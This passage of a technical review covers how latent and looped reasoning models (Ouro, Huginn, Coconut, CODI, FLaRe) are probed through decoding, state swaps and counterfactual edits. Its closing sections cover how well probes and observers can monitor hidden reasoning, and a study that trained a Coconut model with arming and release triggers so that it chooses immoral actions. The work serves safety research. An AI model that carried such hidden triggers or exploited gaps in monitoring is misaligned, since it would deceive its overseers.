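|---|---|
| 1 | Boots, footwear, shoe |
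| 2 | Italy |
| 3 and 4 | Italy |

Truncation could not have shown this, because stopping the model reveals only its next word, and "Italy" is not the next word. "Italy" is also not copied from the prompt, so it is better evidence of reasoning than a number that already appears in the question.

Other prompts took more or fewer loops. For the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, Paris was the top prediction by the end of loop 1. For 47+38, "eighty" already appeared at the end of loop 2, but the middle layers did not settle on the answer until loop 4. These results fit the idea that harder questions need more loops, but they come from a few prompts that Wang and Reid chose by hand.

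It also doesn't show the order that Lu and colleagues looked for. In the table, Italy appears after the boots, but the table doesn't show the currency appearing after Italy. On another set of questions with an unstated intermediate concept, Ouro's answer typically ranked first by the end of loop 2. A loop has 48 layers, so the model could identify both the country and its currency within the same loop.

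In another version, Wang and Reid asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly named the Italian lira. The count for "euro" peaked at 259 in loop 2 and then fell to 188, while the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops. This could mean that Ouro considered "euro" and rejected it, but the counts include the positions where Ouro wrote its reply, and a state there can point to Italy just because "Italian lira" is already in the reply. Counting only the positions before the reply would remove this problem.

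Huginn answered "the Euro". Words related to Italy appeared only 5 times across its 67 virtual layers, which suggests that it never identified the country. But the Jacobian lens can only detect information that affects the state at its target, so if Huginn had identified Italy without using that information, the lens might have missed it.

The riddle also shows why a single lens cannot track a concept through all of Ouro's loops. Italy is readable in the middle layers of both loop 2 and loop 3, but when Wang and Reid mapped the state from one to the other with an average Jacobian, they could no longer recover Italy. The number of layers spanned does not fully explain the loss, because a similar concept in Qwen3.6 survived a span of 39 layers, and the spans they tested in Ouro ranged from 32 to 60. They think each loop converts its results into output form and the next loop converts them back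 in a way that no single average matrix can capture. The next loop might instead compute Italy again from the prompt, and a readout alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

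## Changing the state of a looped model between loops

Decoding left open whether Ouro carries "Italy" from one loop to the next or works it out again each time. Editing the state can help to decide. The experimenter changes the state after loop $r$ and lets the model continue:

$$\tilde h_r = h_r + \Delta, \qquad h_{r+1} = F_\theta(\tilde h_r), \qquad h_{r+2} = F_\theta(h_{r+1}), \ \dots$$

An edited continuous thought stays at its position in the sequence, where later positions can attend to it. But a looped model overwrites its state in every loop, so later loops may rebuild the original content from the question. If the answer then stays the same, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the edited content didn't matter.

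### Concept swaps in Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid used questions that a model answers through an intermediate concept, such as a country. At every token position, they took the part of the state along the Jacobian lens's word direction for the original concept and moved it to the word direction for another concept. If France replaces Italy, for example, a question about the country's capital should get the answer "Paris".

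They made 192 such swaps, 48 in each of four categories, in the middle layers of one or more of Ouro's loops. The table shows how many answers changed as predicted. Swaps between numbers never worked, so the table leaves them out.

| Loops edited | All 192 | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |

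Editing only loop 3 changed 29%. For comparison, the same kind of swap changed 42% of answers in Qwen3.6, which has no loops.

The single-loop edits failed either because later loops undid them or because they came too late. When a swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 by the end of that loop, then dropped to rank 44 by loop 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. No later loop can undo a swap in loop 4, but by then the original answer is already at rank 1, and in failed cases the new one rose only to rank 11. Doubling the strength of the edits in all three loops did not help, as only 7% of the answers changed as predicted.

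Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro must continue through every remaining loop. This is true on average, but not for countries. Swapping countries in loop 2 alone worked almost as often as swapping them in all three loops. They suggest that countries are easier to swap because their directions are less similar to one another. But animals have nearly the same average similarity (0.39, compared with 0.36 for countries), and single-loop swaps mostly failed for them. So it is still unclear why later loops restore some concepts and not others.

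The timing of an edit matters more in Huginn. Because each lens works only for the last one or two loops before its target, Wang and Reid edited up to three windows, each just before a different target. Editing all three changed 25 of 192 answers as predicted (13%). Editing only the last window also changed 25, and editing only the second-to-last changed 5. The total is low partly because Huginn answered only 28 of the 64 unedited questions correctly. When the task was only to name a concept that Huginn was about to produce, the swapped-in concept reached Huginn's top five predictions in 124 of 126 cases.

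### Deleting one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also deleted concepts from the state $h$. For a direction $d$ of length one, the edit is $h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d$. A wider version deletes the ten word directions that together best reconstruct the state at that point. The table shows how many originally correct answers remained correct.

| Deleted | Ouro, loops 2–4 | Ouro, loop 2 | Ouro, loop 4 | Huginn, all windows | Huginn, second-to-last | Huginn, last |
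|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's main concept | 71% | 100% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | – | – | 100% | – | – |
| Ten best-fitting directions | 0% | 14% | 0% | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| Ten random word directions | 88% | – | – | 93% | – | – |

Deleting one direction in Ouro's second loop changed no answers, but deleting ten ruined most of them. Later loops can apparently make up for one missing concept but not for a larger loss, so the first result alone doesn't show that the second loop contributes nothing. In Huginn, even the wider deletion had almost no effect in the second-to-last window, so the timing of the edit, not its size, seems to limit its effect there.

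The loop-2 result for a single direction could also arise because Ouro stores the concept along several directions at once, so that nothing needs rebuilding. The swaps are better evidence of rebuilding because Wang and Reid could watch the new answer rise and fall. In the ten-direction result, part of the damage may come from the size of the edit, since directions chosen to fit the state probably contain much more of it than random ones do.

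A version of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning gave similar results, with 17% of swaps succeeding in loop 2 alone and 35% in loops 2 to 4.

### Cutting and swapping Huginn's input

Huginn's core receives the processed question $e$ at every loop, which gives it an obvious way to rebuild deleted content. Wang and Reid tested this by leaving the state alone and weakening the input from loop $k$ onwards:

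$$s_i = R(\alpha e,\ s_{i-1}) \qquad \text{for } i \ge k$$

With $\alpha = 0.75$, Huginn still produced its usual next word on at least seven of eight prompts. With $\alpha$ at 0.25 or less, it did so on none, even when the input was weakened for only the last four of sixteen loops. Removing the input completely from loop 8 onward worsened the typical rank of the correct answer in the readout from 11 to 2,749 within that loop. The rank soon reached about 40,000, no better than chance.

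If the state stored the answer in memory, the answer should have survived the removal of the input, because it was already readable several loops earlier. But the core had always received its input at full strength, so removing it may simply have broken the model, much as all-zero thoughts disrupted CODI.

Swapping the input avoids most of this problem. Wang and Reid used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, and replaced one prompt's $e$ with the other's partway through the loops. Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops of the swap, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

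So on these prompts, the lasting information is in the input, and Huginn keeps using it to recompute the result in its state. In the earlier experiment, "Tokyo" was probably readable throughout Huginn's loops because Huginn kept recalculating it, not because the state stored it.

This fits Huginn's training, in which every run starts from random noise, so a state left over from another prompt is just another starting point. The prompts were also simple enough to answer within a few loops. On a problem that needed ten loops, four would not be enough to solve it from scratch, so the state would have to preserve what the model had already worked out.

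*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports the same effect in earlier recurrent networks, which solve mazes by repeating one block, with or without receiving the maze again each time. The experimenters ran a network on maze B for 50 iterations, then moved its internal features into a run on maze A. Networks that kept receiving maze A recovered and solved it. Without the repeated input, a network would go on to solve B, because its features are its only information about which maze it is working on.

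Ouro receives the question only once. Whatever its later loops rebuild must come from traces of the question that remain in its hidden states.

### Two small models trained only on answers

Released language models differ in too many ways to show which part of the design matters, and their questions seldom have a known series of steps. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, instead trained small looped models on chains of relations. Each problem gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end. The models have three layers and trained on chains of up to 11 relations, with a loss only on the final answer. Liang and colleagues compared two designs, where $B$ is the block of layers and $e$ the embedded input:

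| | MR-Loop | DR-Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $h^{(0)} = 0$ | $h^{(0)} = e$ |
| Each loop | $h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)} + e)$ | $h^{(t+1)} = B(h^{(t)})$ |
| Number of loops | Equal to the number of input tokens | Random in training, from 2 to 8, and a free choice afterwards |
| Answer position | A marker at the end of the input | A padding token after the input |

The names stand for matched and decoupled recurrence. The designs also differ in normalisation and attention, so a difference between their results may not come from the repeated input.

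MR-Loop and DR-Loop learned to solve the chains differently. MR-Loop keeps the current entity at the end marker and attends to the next relation in each loop. DR-Loop writes each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, moving one or two positions along the chain per loop.

To test whether DR-Loop uses these entities, Liang and colleagues ran a donor problem with a different starting entity but the same relations. Suppose that Ann's mentor is Ben, Ben's is Cat, Cat's is Dan and Dan's is Ann, and that Ann and Cat are neighbours, as are Ben and Dan. The original problem starts from Ann and the donor from Ben:

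| Position | Start | 1: mentor | 2: neighbour | 3: mentor | 4: neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann | Ben | Dan | Ann | Cat |
| Donor | Ben | Cat | Ann | Ben | Dan |
| Original with a swap at 2 | Ann | Ben | **Ann** | Ben | Dan |

If the model uses the state at position 2, it should continue from Ann and answer "Dan". No relation maps two different entities to the same one, so the original and donor answers always differ.

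In the real experiment, the chains had 14 relations, three more than in training. Liang and colleagues swapped the state at position 5 and repeated the swap in every loop from the third to the last:

$$\tilde h_5^{(t)} = h_5^{(t),\,\text{donor}} \qquad \text{for every } t \ge 2$$

After a swap, DR-Loop gave the predicted final answer in 73.4% of 64 cases and the original answer in 12.5%. Without a swap, it answered 85.9% of the problems correctly. Two other models gave the predicted answer in 51.6% and 50.0% of cases.

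The donor state could not have contained the answer, because position 5 can attend only to the start and the first five relations. DR-Loop had to apply the other nine relations itself. But the swap also caused some general disruption. At position 12, a donor that had reached the same entity by another route lowered the average probability of the correct next entity from 0.745 to 0.344. A donor with a different entity lowered it to 0.038.

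For MR-Loop, Liang and colleagues replaced the entity at the end marker with one from an unrelated chain. If the marker now holds Cat and the next relation in the original problem is "neighbour", the model should produce Cat's neighbour, Ann. At the 14th relation, the model produced the expected entity in 95.2% of cases and never the original one.

### Content in an unusable form

MR-Loop receives the same input in every loop, so the information about which relation comes next has to be in the state. Liang and colleagues found that the state at a relation's position differs between the loop when the model uses the relation (live) and two loops later (used). They averaged this difference over positions 5 to 11 to get one direction for each point in the network where they recorded the state.

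They then edited the state of the 14th relation during the loop that should use it, in chains of 19 relations, and checked the next entity:

| State of the 14th relation | Correct next entity |
|---|---|
| Live (unedited) | 93.8% |
| Replaced with its own used state | 9.4% |
| Used state plus the live direction | 93.8% |
| Used state plus a random direction of the same length | 9.4% |

The relation remained in the input throughout. In a shorter chain, the same replacement moved the model's attention to the following relation, as if it had already processed this one. The direction came from positions within the training range but also worked at positions beyond it, which suggests that MR-Loop marks its progress in the same way at every position.

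Entities in DR-Loop have a similar property. Liang and colleagues copied the second entity of a chain to a later position and measured the probability of the entity that the next relation should give. The probability was 0.650 with a fresh copy and 0.038 with a copy taken five loops later, although the logit lens still identified the entity correctly in 96.9% of cases. Adding one direction to the later copy raised the probability to 0.698.

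A swap can therefore fail because the donor state came from the wrong moment, even if it contains the right entity. An experimenter who decoded the old copy and found that swapping it had no effect might wrongly conclude that the model never uses the entity.

The state can also determine which operation a loop performs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a linear map that changes the state just before an extra loop and leaves the looped layers unchanged. One map made the loop advance one step along a graph in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two steps in 98.2%. They also applied such a map before each of loops 2 to 4 in a version of Ouro fine-tuned to follow letters passed between people, which raised correct answers on eight-step problems from 0 to 251 of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the edited run into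 an unedited one gave 248 correct answers, so the edit seems to work mostly by changing what the model attends to. Because the maps were trained to produce these results, they show what a state can control, but not necessarily how the model normally uses it.

### When one edit is enough

Liang and colleagues repeated their DR-Loop swap in every remaining loop, so it doesn't show whether a single edit would last. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, tested this on a six-loop model similar to DR-Loop, using chains of ten relations. They edited one position in one loop and changed only the part of the state that a probe had linked to the entity:

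$$h' = h + P\,(h^{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the directions that distinguish entities. After a single edit in loops 2 to 5, the model gave the donor's final answer in 79% to 97% of cases, at least 67 percentage points more often than after an edit of the same size in random directions. When the donor had reached the same entity by another route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. After edits in the first four loops, the new answer almost never appeared before loop 5, so the model must have continued the calculation from the edited entity.

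Whether later loops undo an edit thus depends on the model, and repeating the input is not enough to make them do so. MR-Loop receives its input in every loop but hardly ever recovers from its own mistakes. On 64 chains of 19 relations, 21 runs went wrong before the last steps, and none returned to the correct path and stayed on it. To recover, the model would have to go back to an earlier entity, but it has overwritten that entity and has too few loops left to start again. Huginn, by contrast, recovered from a swapped input on questions that it could answer again in four loops.

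### Correct answers without recoverable steps

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models that solve longer chains than they trained on form every intermediate value. MR-Loop appears to do so on relation chains, judging by the logit lens. It also solves longer chains of arithmetic modulo 50, but the early values are mostly unreadable and become clear only near the end. DR-Loop gives correct answers on some chains of lookup tables even though many intermediate values never become clearly readable.

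As with CODI on the same kind of arithmetic, the model may not need the exact values, because some steps discard information. Suppose the only remaining step is to multiply by 10 and add 1, modulo 50. Starting from 3 gives 31, and starting from 8 gives $81 - 50 = 31$. The model needs only the value's remainder after division by 5, so a readout for "3" or "8" could detect neither. In relation chains, the model needs the exact entity, because different entities always lead to different answers.

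Success on longer chains is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the intended steps. If we can't decode those steps from the model's state, that is also weak evidence that it doesn't follow them, since it may work step by step with remainders, or with values in a form that the logit lens misses.

Lost distinctions can't explain every case. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock et al., 2026) trained small looped models to follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes, where no two nodes lead to the same node. In most of the models examined, the nodes appeared in order as the loops progressed. One model that ran its block 16 times reached the eighth node correctly, but trained probes never found nodes 2 to 7. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so these nodes may have been represented at other positions. The model might also have combined links, for example by working out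 where two links lead, then four, then eight, which would let it reach the answer without visiting every node.

Swaps can help distinguish these possibilities, but only with a suitable donor. When Sesodia and colleagues copied a state from a problem with the same cycle and a different start, a model that ran its block eight times switched completely to the donor's answer. In two of three training runs, a swap after the second loop was enough. The answer would switch whether the state contained the current node, the starting node or a partly finished answer. A donor with a different cycle gives a stricter test, because a model that stores only the current node should continue from the donor's node along the original cycle. This happened in only one of five training runs.

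## What the tests can separate when no reasoning is written

In a model that writes out its steps, experimenters can call reasoning explicit if it depends on the text and implicit if it doesn't. This division does not work for continuous thoughts or loops, which are hidden computation like everything else inside the model. It helps to ask three narrower questions instead:

1. Does the model compute the answer while it reads the question or during the latent iterations?
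2. Do the iterations contain steps that an experimenter can identify?
3. Does the answer depend on those steps?

Different tests can give different results for the same model. On ProsQA, the final answer can be decoded from Coconut's thoughts, but the model apparently reaches that answer while processing the puzzle and does not need the thoughts.

The small CODI model that Liang and Pan trained on modular arithmetic is a more surprising case. Much of the intermediate value is already present at the token that opens the latent phase, but the answer position can't get it from there. In their blocking experiment, any one of the first four latent thoughts restored most of the accuracy, but the opening token alone did not. The model therefore needs the thoughts, even though they seem to pass on a result more than they compute it.

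Looped models run their loops even while reading the question. An experimenter can therefore ask in which loop and at which position a result appears, but not whether it appeared before the looping began.

### What each test should find

The table lists the expected results of five tests under four accounts of what continuous thoughts do. These expectations are inferred from how the tests work and are not published results. They assume that removing thoughts or adding noise does not in itself disrupt the model, and that the intermediate values of the donor problems are known.

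| Account | Removal | Noise | Same-value swap | Different-value swap | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thoughts are idle | No change | No change | No change | No change | Nothing, or values copied from the question's hidden states |
| They carry intermediate values that the model needs | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | No change | The predicted new answer | The values |
| They add computation that nobody can read | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls, unless the donor shares the unreadable content | Accuracy falls, without the predicted answer | Nothing relevant |
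| They duplicate a route through the question | Little change | Little change | No change | Mostly the original answer, sometimes the predicted one | The values |

Readable values fit three of the four accounts, so decoding alone does little to separate them. A different-value swap is more informative because it can produce a particular wrong answer that idle thoughts would not. The results for CODI on the team problem fall between the second and fourth rows. Same-value swaps did no harm, while different-value swaps made the predicted answer more common but left most answers unchanged.

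Training one model to answer both with and without thoughts, as in the three-mode experiments, shows how much the thoughts add to accuracy, but not which of these accounts is right.

### Cases that look the same

If the thoughts duplicate a route through the question, and the answer always follows the question when the two disagree, all five tests give the same results as they would for idle thoughts that hold copied values. To separate these cases, an experimenter has to weaken the question. Cywinski and colleagues did this by blurring its numbers, and Aswal and colleagues did it by giving the model a partner problem. The original thoughts then restored part of the original behaviour on arithmetic, but almost none on ProsQA. A failure to restore it is still ambiguous, because a model with a weakened question may be unable to use good thoughts.

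A model may also use the extra positions but ignore the vectors fed into them. Removing the positions would then lower accuracy, while adding noise to the vectors or swapping them would have no effect. A model that has only learned to answer after six latent positions would show the same pattern. Retraining the model without those positions can help distinguish these cases.

If a same-value swap lowers accuracy, the original thought may have carried unreadable content that the donor lacked, or the donor may have clashed with the question and disrupted the model's computation. A swap can't confirm that a thought carries unreadable content in the way it can confirm that a thought carries a number, because nobody can predict which answer the unreadable content should produce.

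Swaps can also fail to distinguish an intermediate value from a finished answer. The team problem distinguishes the two, but in Liang and Pan's swaps the donor and recipient had the same last input, so a model would answer 26 whether it used the donor's intermediate value or copied the donor's answer. They needed other evidence that the thoughts hold the intermediate value, such as the finding that the last input never appears in the thoughts.

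Models, including looped ones, can answer correctly without readable steps. This result is just as ambiguous, because the model may have worked out the answer while reading the prompt or may store its steps in a form that the readout misses.

Another possible sign that thoughts are idle is that they barely change from one to the next, but positions that look static can still matter. Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. On ProsQA, no fitted model did much better than copying the previous thought, in either Coconut or CODI. On arithmetic, copying failed for both, and a small neural network predicted best. For the pause-token model, however, copying worked best even on arithmetic, where patching the pause positions recovers 0.43 of the original output.

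### Editing the question instead of the thoughts

An experimenter can avoid the problem of unnatural vectors by changing only the input text. Jin and colleagues edited ProsQA puzzles so that the correct answer switched to the other option. Suppose the puzzle asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, and the rules lead from Tom to "lempus". The edit changes one rule on that path, for example from "Every yumpus is a lempus" to "Every yumpus is a scrompus", and leaves the question and all the other rules the same.

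A search program checked that the edited rules no longer led to the original answer and did lead to the other one. It first tried editing the last rule on the path, which worked for 335 of the 500 test puzzles, and then other rules that every path had to use, which worked for 70 more. The other 95 puzzles had alternative paths that no single edit could cut off. The 405 verified pairs have somewhat longer paths on average than the full test set.

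If $x$ is the original puzzle with answer $A$, and $x'$ is the edited puzzle with answer $B$, then counterfactual responsiveness is

$$\mathrm{CFR} = \Pr\big[\hat y(x') = B \,\big|\, \hat y(x) = A\big] = \frac{\Pr\big[\hat y(x)=A \text{ and } \hat y(x')=B\big]}{\Pr\big[\hat y(x)=A\big]}$$

For example, Coconut on GPT-2 solved 391 of the 405 original puzzles and followed the edit in 65 of those, so its score is $65/391 = 0.166$. In the other 326, it kept the original answer. The scores of the four GPT-2 models, each at its best point in training, were:

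| Model | Counterfactual responsiveness |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.725 |
| Coconut | 0.166 |
| CODI | 0.038 |
| Direct answer | 0.003 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the three low scores don't come from guessing. These models keep giving the original answer after the edit has made it unreachable, so the edit leaves most of what they rely on unchanged. Coconut was more accurate than the written-reasoning model on the original puzzles (96.5% against 75.6%), so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model follows the rules to the answer.

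To check whether the models fail on any edited puzzle, Jin and colleagues made a second edit, one that left the answer the same, to each of 345 puzzles. The finished Coconut solved 96.8% of these but only 20.9% of the ones whose answer had changed, so editing alone does not make it fail. But a model that gave its original answer after every edit would also do well when the answer stayed the same, and edits that change the answer might be harder in some other way.

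### Responsiveness during training

Coconut was more responsive earlier in training. Jin and colleagues measured its responsiveness after every pass through the training data. Between passes 11 and 20, as Coconut went from two thoughts to three, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness fell from 0.695 to 0.283. The share of all edited puzzles that it solved also fell, from 60.7% to 27.9%, so the drop in responsiveness doesn't come from counting only puzzles whose original versions it had solved.

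The largest drop, 0.31, came between passes 15 and 16, when the third thought replaced the third written step. In two more training runs, the drops at the same point were 0.45 and 0.39, and Coconut on Llama showed a similar decline. CODI, which uses six thoughts from the start, was barely responsive at any stage.

The timing suggests that losing written steps causes the decline, but the model had also trained for longer. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a version that stayed at two thoughts for six more passes. Its responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first pass with three thoughts. It fell most, from 0.63 to 0.25, on three-step puzzles, which had just lost their last written step. This is good evidence that the change of stage triggers the drop, rather than the amount of training.

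In ordinary Coconut training, a thought gets no target of its own when it replaces a written step. Jin and colleagues restored one. If $h_j$ is the state that the model feeds into position $j$ and $c_j$ is the first token of the category reached by step $j$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|T|+m}\Big[\sum_{t\in T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(c_j \mid h_j)\Big]$$

where $T$ is the remaining text and $m$ is the number of steps that thoughts have replaced. A different version kept the old loss but used an earlier stage for 30% of the examples, so that the model went on practising with some written steps. Another version combined both changes. The table shows how the finished models did with six thoughts, and with two thoughts followed by written steps.

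| Training | Six thoughts: accuracy | Six thoughts: responsiveness | Two thoughts, then text: accuracy | Two thoughts, then text: responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 0.101 | 89.5% | 0.101 |
| Target for each thought | 95.6% | 0.296 | 84.6% | 0.274 |
| Return to earlier stages | 91.7% | 0.093 | 83.6% | 0.532 |
| Both | 95.8% | 0.282 | 88.0% | 0.555 |

Giving each thought a target almost triples responsiveness without lowering accuracy, but responsiveness stays well below that of written reasoning. Returning to earlier stages has no effect when all the reasoning is latent and helps only when the model can write some of its steps. This suggests that the ability to follow an edit still depends on the written steps.

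### Why following an edit is not enough

If a model finds its answer by tracing the rules, it must change that answer when the rules are edited to lead to a different one, apart from occasional mistakes. A very low score for following edits is therefore strong evidence against this kind of reasoning.

A high score is weaker evidence, because a model using a shortcut can also follow an edit. In the 335 pairs where the edit changes the last rule, it replaces a rule that ends in the right category with one that ends in the wrong category. A model that picked whichever category appeared in more rules could follow many of these edits without tracing a path.

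The score also doesn't show where the reasoning happens, since it doesn't involve the latent states. Jin and colleagues tested this separately by exchanging thoughts between the original and edited versions of each puzzle. Only 2 of 2,430 answers changed, whether they exchanged the first two thoughts or all of them. This was true even in tests after pass 15, when the model still followed about two thirds of the edits. At that point, the information that made it change its answer probably came from the question and the remaining written steps. The thoughts might also have held this information, but the model kept its own question and could have recovered the information from there.

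Giving each thought a target makes the thoughts more likely to contain the steps, but it leaves the same doubt about whether the model uses them. SIM-CoT, which does something similar, solved ProsQA just as well without its thoughts. Exchanging thoughts between edited pairs in the newly trained models would show whether the models' higher responsiveness depends on the thoughts.

### Reading a twin's thoughts and following them

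A stricter test changes the question, inserts the resulting thoughts into the original problem, and checks both what those thoughts contain and what the model answers. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) uses this test to compare Coconut and CODI with the paper's own model, FLaRe.

FLaRe produces its thoughts differently from Coconut and CODI. An encoder first learns to compress written solutions, which contain only equations, into eight vectors, and a decoder learns to turn the vectors back into text. A language model then learns to produce such vectors from a question by flow matching, a method of turning random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. If $\bar z$ is the code of a solution and $\epsilon$ is noise, the model sees a mixture of the two and learns the direction from noise to code:

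$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad v_\theta(z_t, t, q) \approx \bar z - \epsilon$$

where $q$ is the question. To solve a new problem, it starts from pure noise, takes 20 steps and answers from the question and the finished vectors. The decoder plays no part in the answer, but it lets an experimenter read the thought as a list of equations. In a second training phase, the model learns from those of its own thoughts that decode to correct answers.

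The twin test changes one number in a problem. Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question asks how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is $9\times2+3=21$. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is $8\times2+3=19$. Ouali and colleagues ran the model on the twin, saved its thoughts, and put all of them into a run on the original problem. If the model answers 19, its answer matches the inserted thoughts rather than the question, which would give 21. The test is a different-value swap in which the donor and recipient problems are otherwise identical.

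They made 824 such pairs from GSM8k. The models, all built on Llama 3.2 1B, included PCCoT, which refines 24 latent tokens together in three rounds. The last column includes only the pairs where the model solves both problems without a swap, because the moved thoughts are then more likely to be right.

| Model | Keeps the original answer | Neither | Follows the twin | Follows the twin, both problems solved |
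|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 20.8% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe, first phase | 8.7% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe, second phase | 15.0% | 47.7% | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The last column is the fairest for the latent models, because a model can't reach the twin's answer from a wrong thought. In at least 96% of the cases where FLaRe gave neither answer, it also got the twin wrong. This was rarely a problem for the written-reasoning model, because the experimenters supplied it with correct steps.

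When all the thoughts were moved at once, CODI's answers followed the twin in 68.4% of the solvable pairs. This is much clearer evidence that CODI uses its thoughts than the swaps of single thoughts gave, because no original copy remains among the later thoughts. The moved thoughts mostly had no effect on Coconut's answers, as expected from its weak arithmetic on Llama.

FLaRe's second phase raised its accuracy on GSM8k from 55.3% to 59.1% but made it less likely to follow the twin's thoughts. Coconut also became more accurate on ProsQA while one measure of its reasoning got worse. After the first phase, FLaRe still solved 40.6% of the problems from the question alone, with no thought, but only 5.9% when given a thought from an unrelated question. A thought can therefore override what the model gets from the question.

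Following the twin doesn't show that someone reading the thoughts would have predicted the change. Ouali and colleagues therefore checked whether the decoded thoughts contained the twin's values in pairs where the edit changes an intermediate value. They read FLaRe's thoughts with its decoder and the others with the logit lens, using only the top token.

| Model | Answer follows the twin | Decoding shows the twin's values | Both |
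|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 40.3% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 34.9% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 8.9% | 44.7% | 6.4% |
| FLaRe, first phase | 44.1% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second phase | 44.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |

Coconut's thoughts are more readable than CODI's here but have much less effect on the answer. In about 60% of the cases where CODI's answer followed the twin, the readout had not shown the twin's values, compared with less than a tenth of such cases for FLaRe.

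If reading and following were unrelated, the "both" column would be about the product of the two separate rates, which is 10% for CODI and 36% for FLaRe after its first phase. The observed rates are 16% and 41%, so reading and following are connected in both models, but FLaRe's higher score comes largely from having more readable thoughts. Some of that readability may come from the decoder, a language model with three billion parameters. It is not given the question when it writes out the equations, but if the thought contains "8×2", the decoder could work out the 16 itself.

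The joint test also can't distinguish a model that uses an intermediate step from one that only uses the final answer. FLaRe's thoughts encode a whole solution, including its final result, so a model that reads 19 from the twin's thought passes the test without using the 16. FLaRe's encoder can turn any written solution into a thought, so an experimenter could check for this by encoding "8×2=16, 16+3=21" and seeing whether the model answers 19 or 21. This would be close to the inserted-mistake test from 2023, which seemed to have no good equivalent for vectors.

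### Detecting a property without explaining it

Someone who only wants to know whether a model is misbehaving may not need to know how it reasons. Researchers call a behaviour monitorable if an observer, such as another model or a trained classifier, can use the available information to detect it better than a simple baseline can. Faithfulness is about how the reasoning relates to the model's computation, while monitorability also depends on how good the observer is.

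*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows with written reasoning that neither property guarantees the other. (This is a different group from the one that traced disturbances between thoughts.) In one study, a model analysed code for security flaws. Deleting a direction linked to identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the model used what it wrote about. But a jury of three language models, even with the reference answer, judged the quality of the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common label.

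Their other study had the opposite result. An observer correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the change failed. The observer didn't need the reasoning either, since a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, made a similar comparison between written and latent reasoning. They added a hint containing the correct answer to some questions and defined reliance on the hint as

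$$Y = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \hat y_{\text{hint}} \ne \hat y_{\text{no hint}} \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_{\text{hint}} = \text{the hinted answer}$$

and $Y=0$ otherwise. The observer sees only the run with the hint. It can't identify reliance from the answer alone, because a model that gives the hinted answer may have reached it independently. They also trained the models to use hints, so that each did so often enough to study.

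The best observer overall was a probe on the hidden states at the answer. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random case where the model relied on a hint above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On GSM8k, the probe averaged about 0.9 for written reasoning, CODI, SIM-CoT and a model that answers directly. The direct-answer model has no thoughts, so detecting reliance on a hint need not reveal anything about latent reasoning.

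Written steps helped text-based observers mainly when the steps contradicted the answer. On GSM8k, the final answer disagreed with the last computed step in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. For latent models, an observer trained on logit-lens readouts did about as well as one trained on written steps. On questions about everyday knowledge, where many explanations can support the same answer, neither written steps nor readouts helped much. Whatever the question, SIM-CoT's decoder produced variations on a sentence beginning "People".

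Ferreira and colleagues also tested the probes on new datasets. On arithmetic, the scores fell by at most 0.05. On everyday knowledge, CODI's fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's from about 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to chance. A probe can rely on a pattern that happens to accompany the behaviour in its training data but may be absent elsewhere.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for a hidden property in the latent thoughts. He trained a Coconut model based on GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with moral and immoral lines of reasoning, and added two trigger tokens, an arming trigger and a release trigger. The training data paired immoral reasoning with a moral action when only the arming trigger was present, and with an immoral action when both were. The model behaved as intended, choosing moral actions 91.7% of the time with the arming trigger alone, 93.8% with the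 release trigger alone and 12.4% with both.

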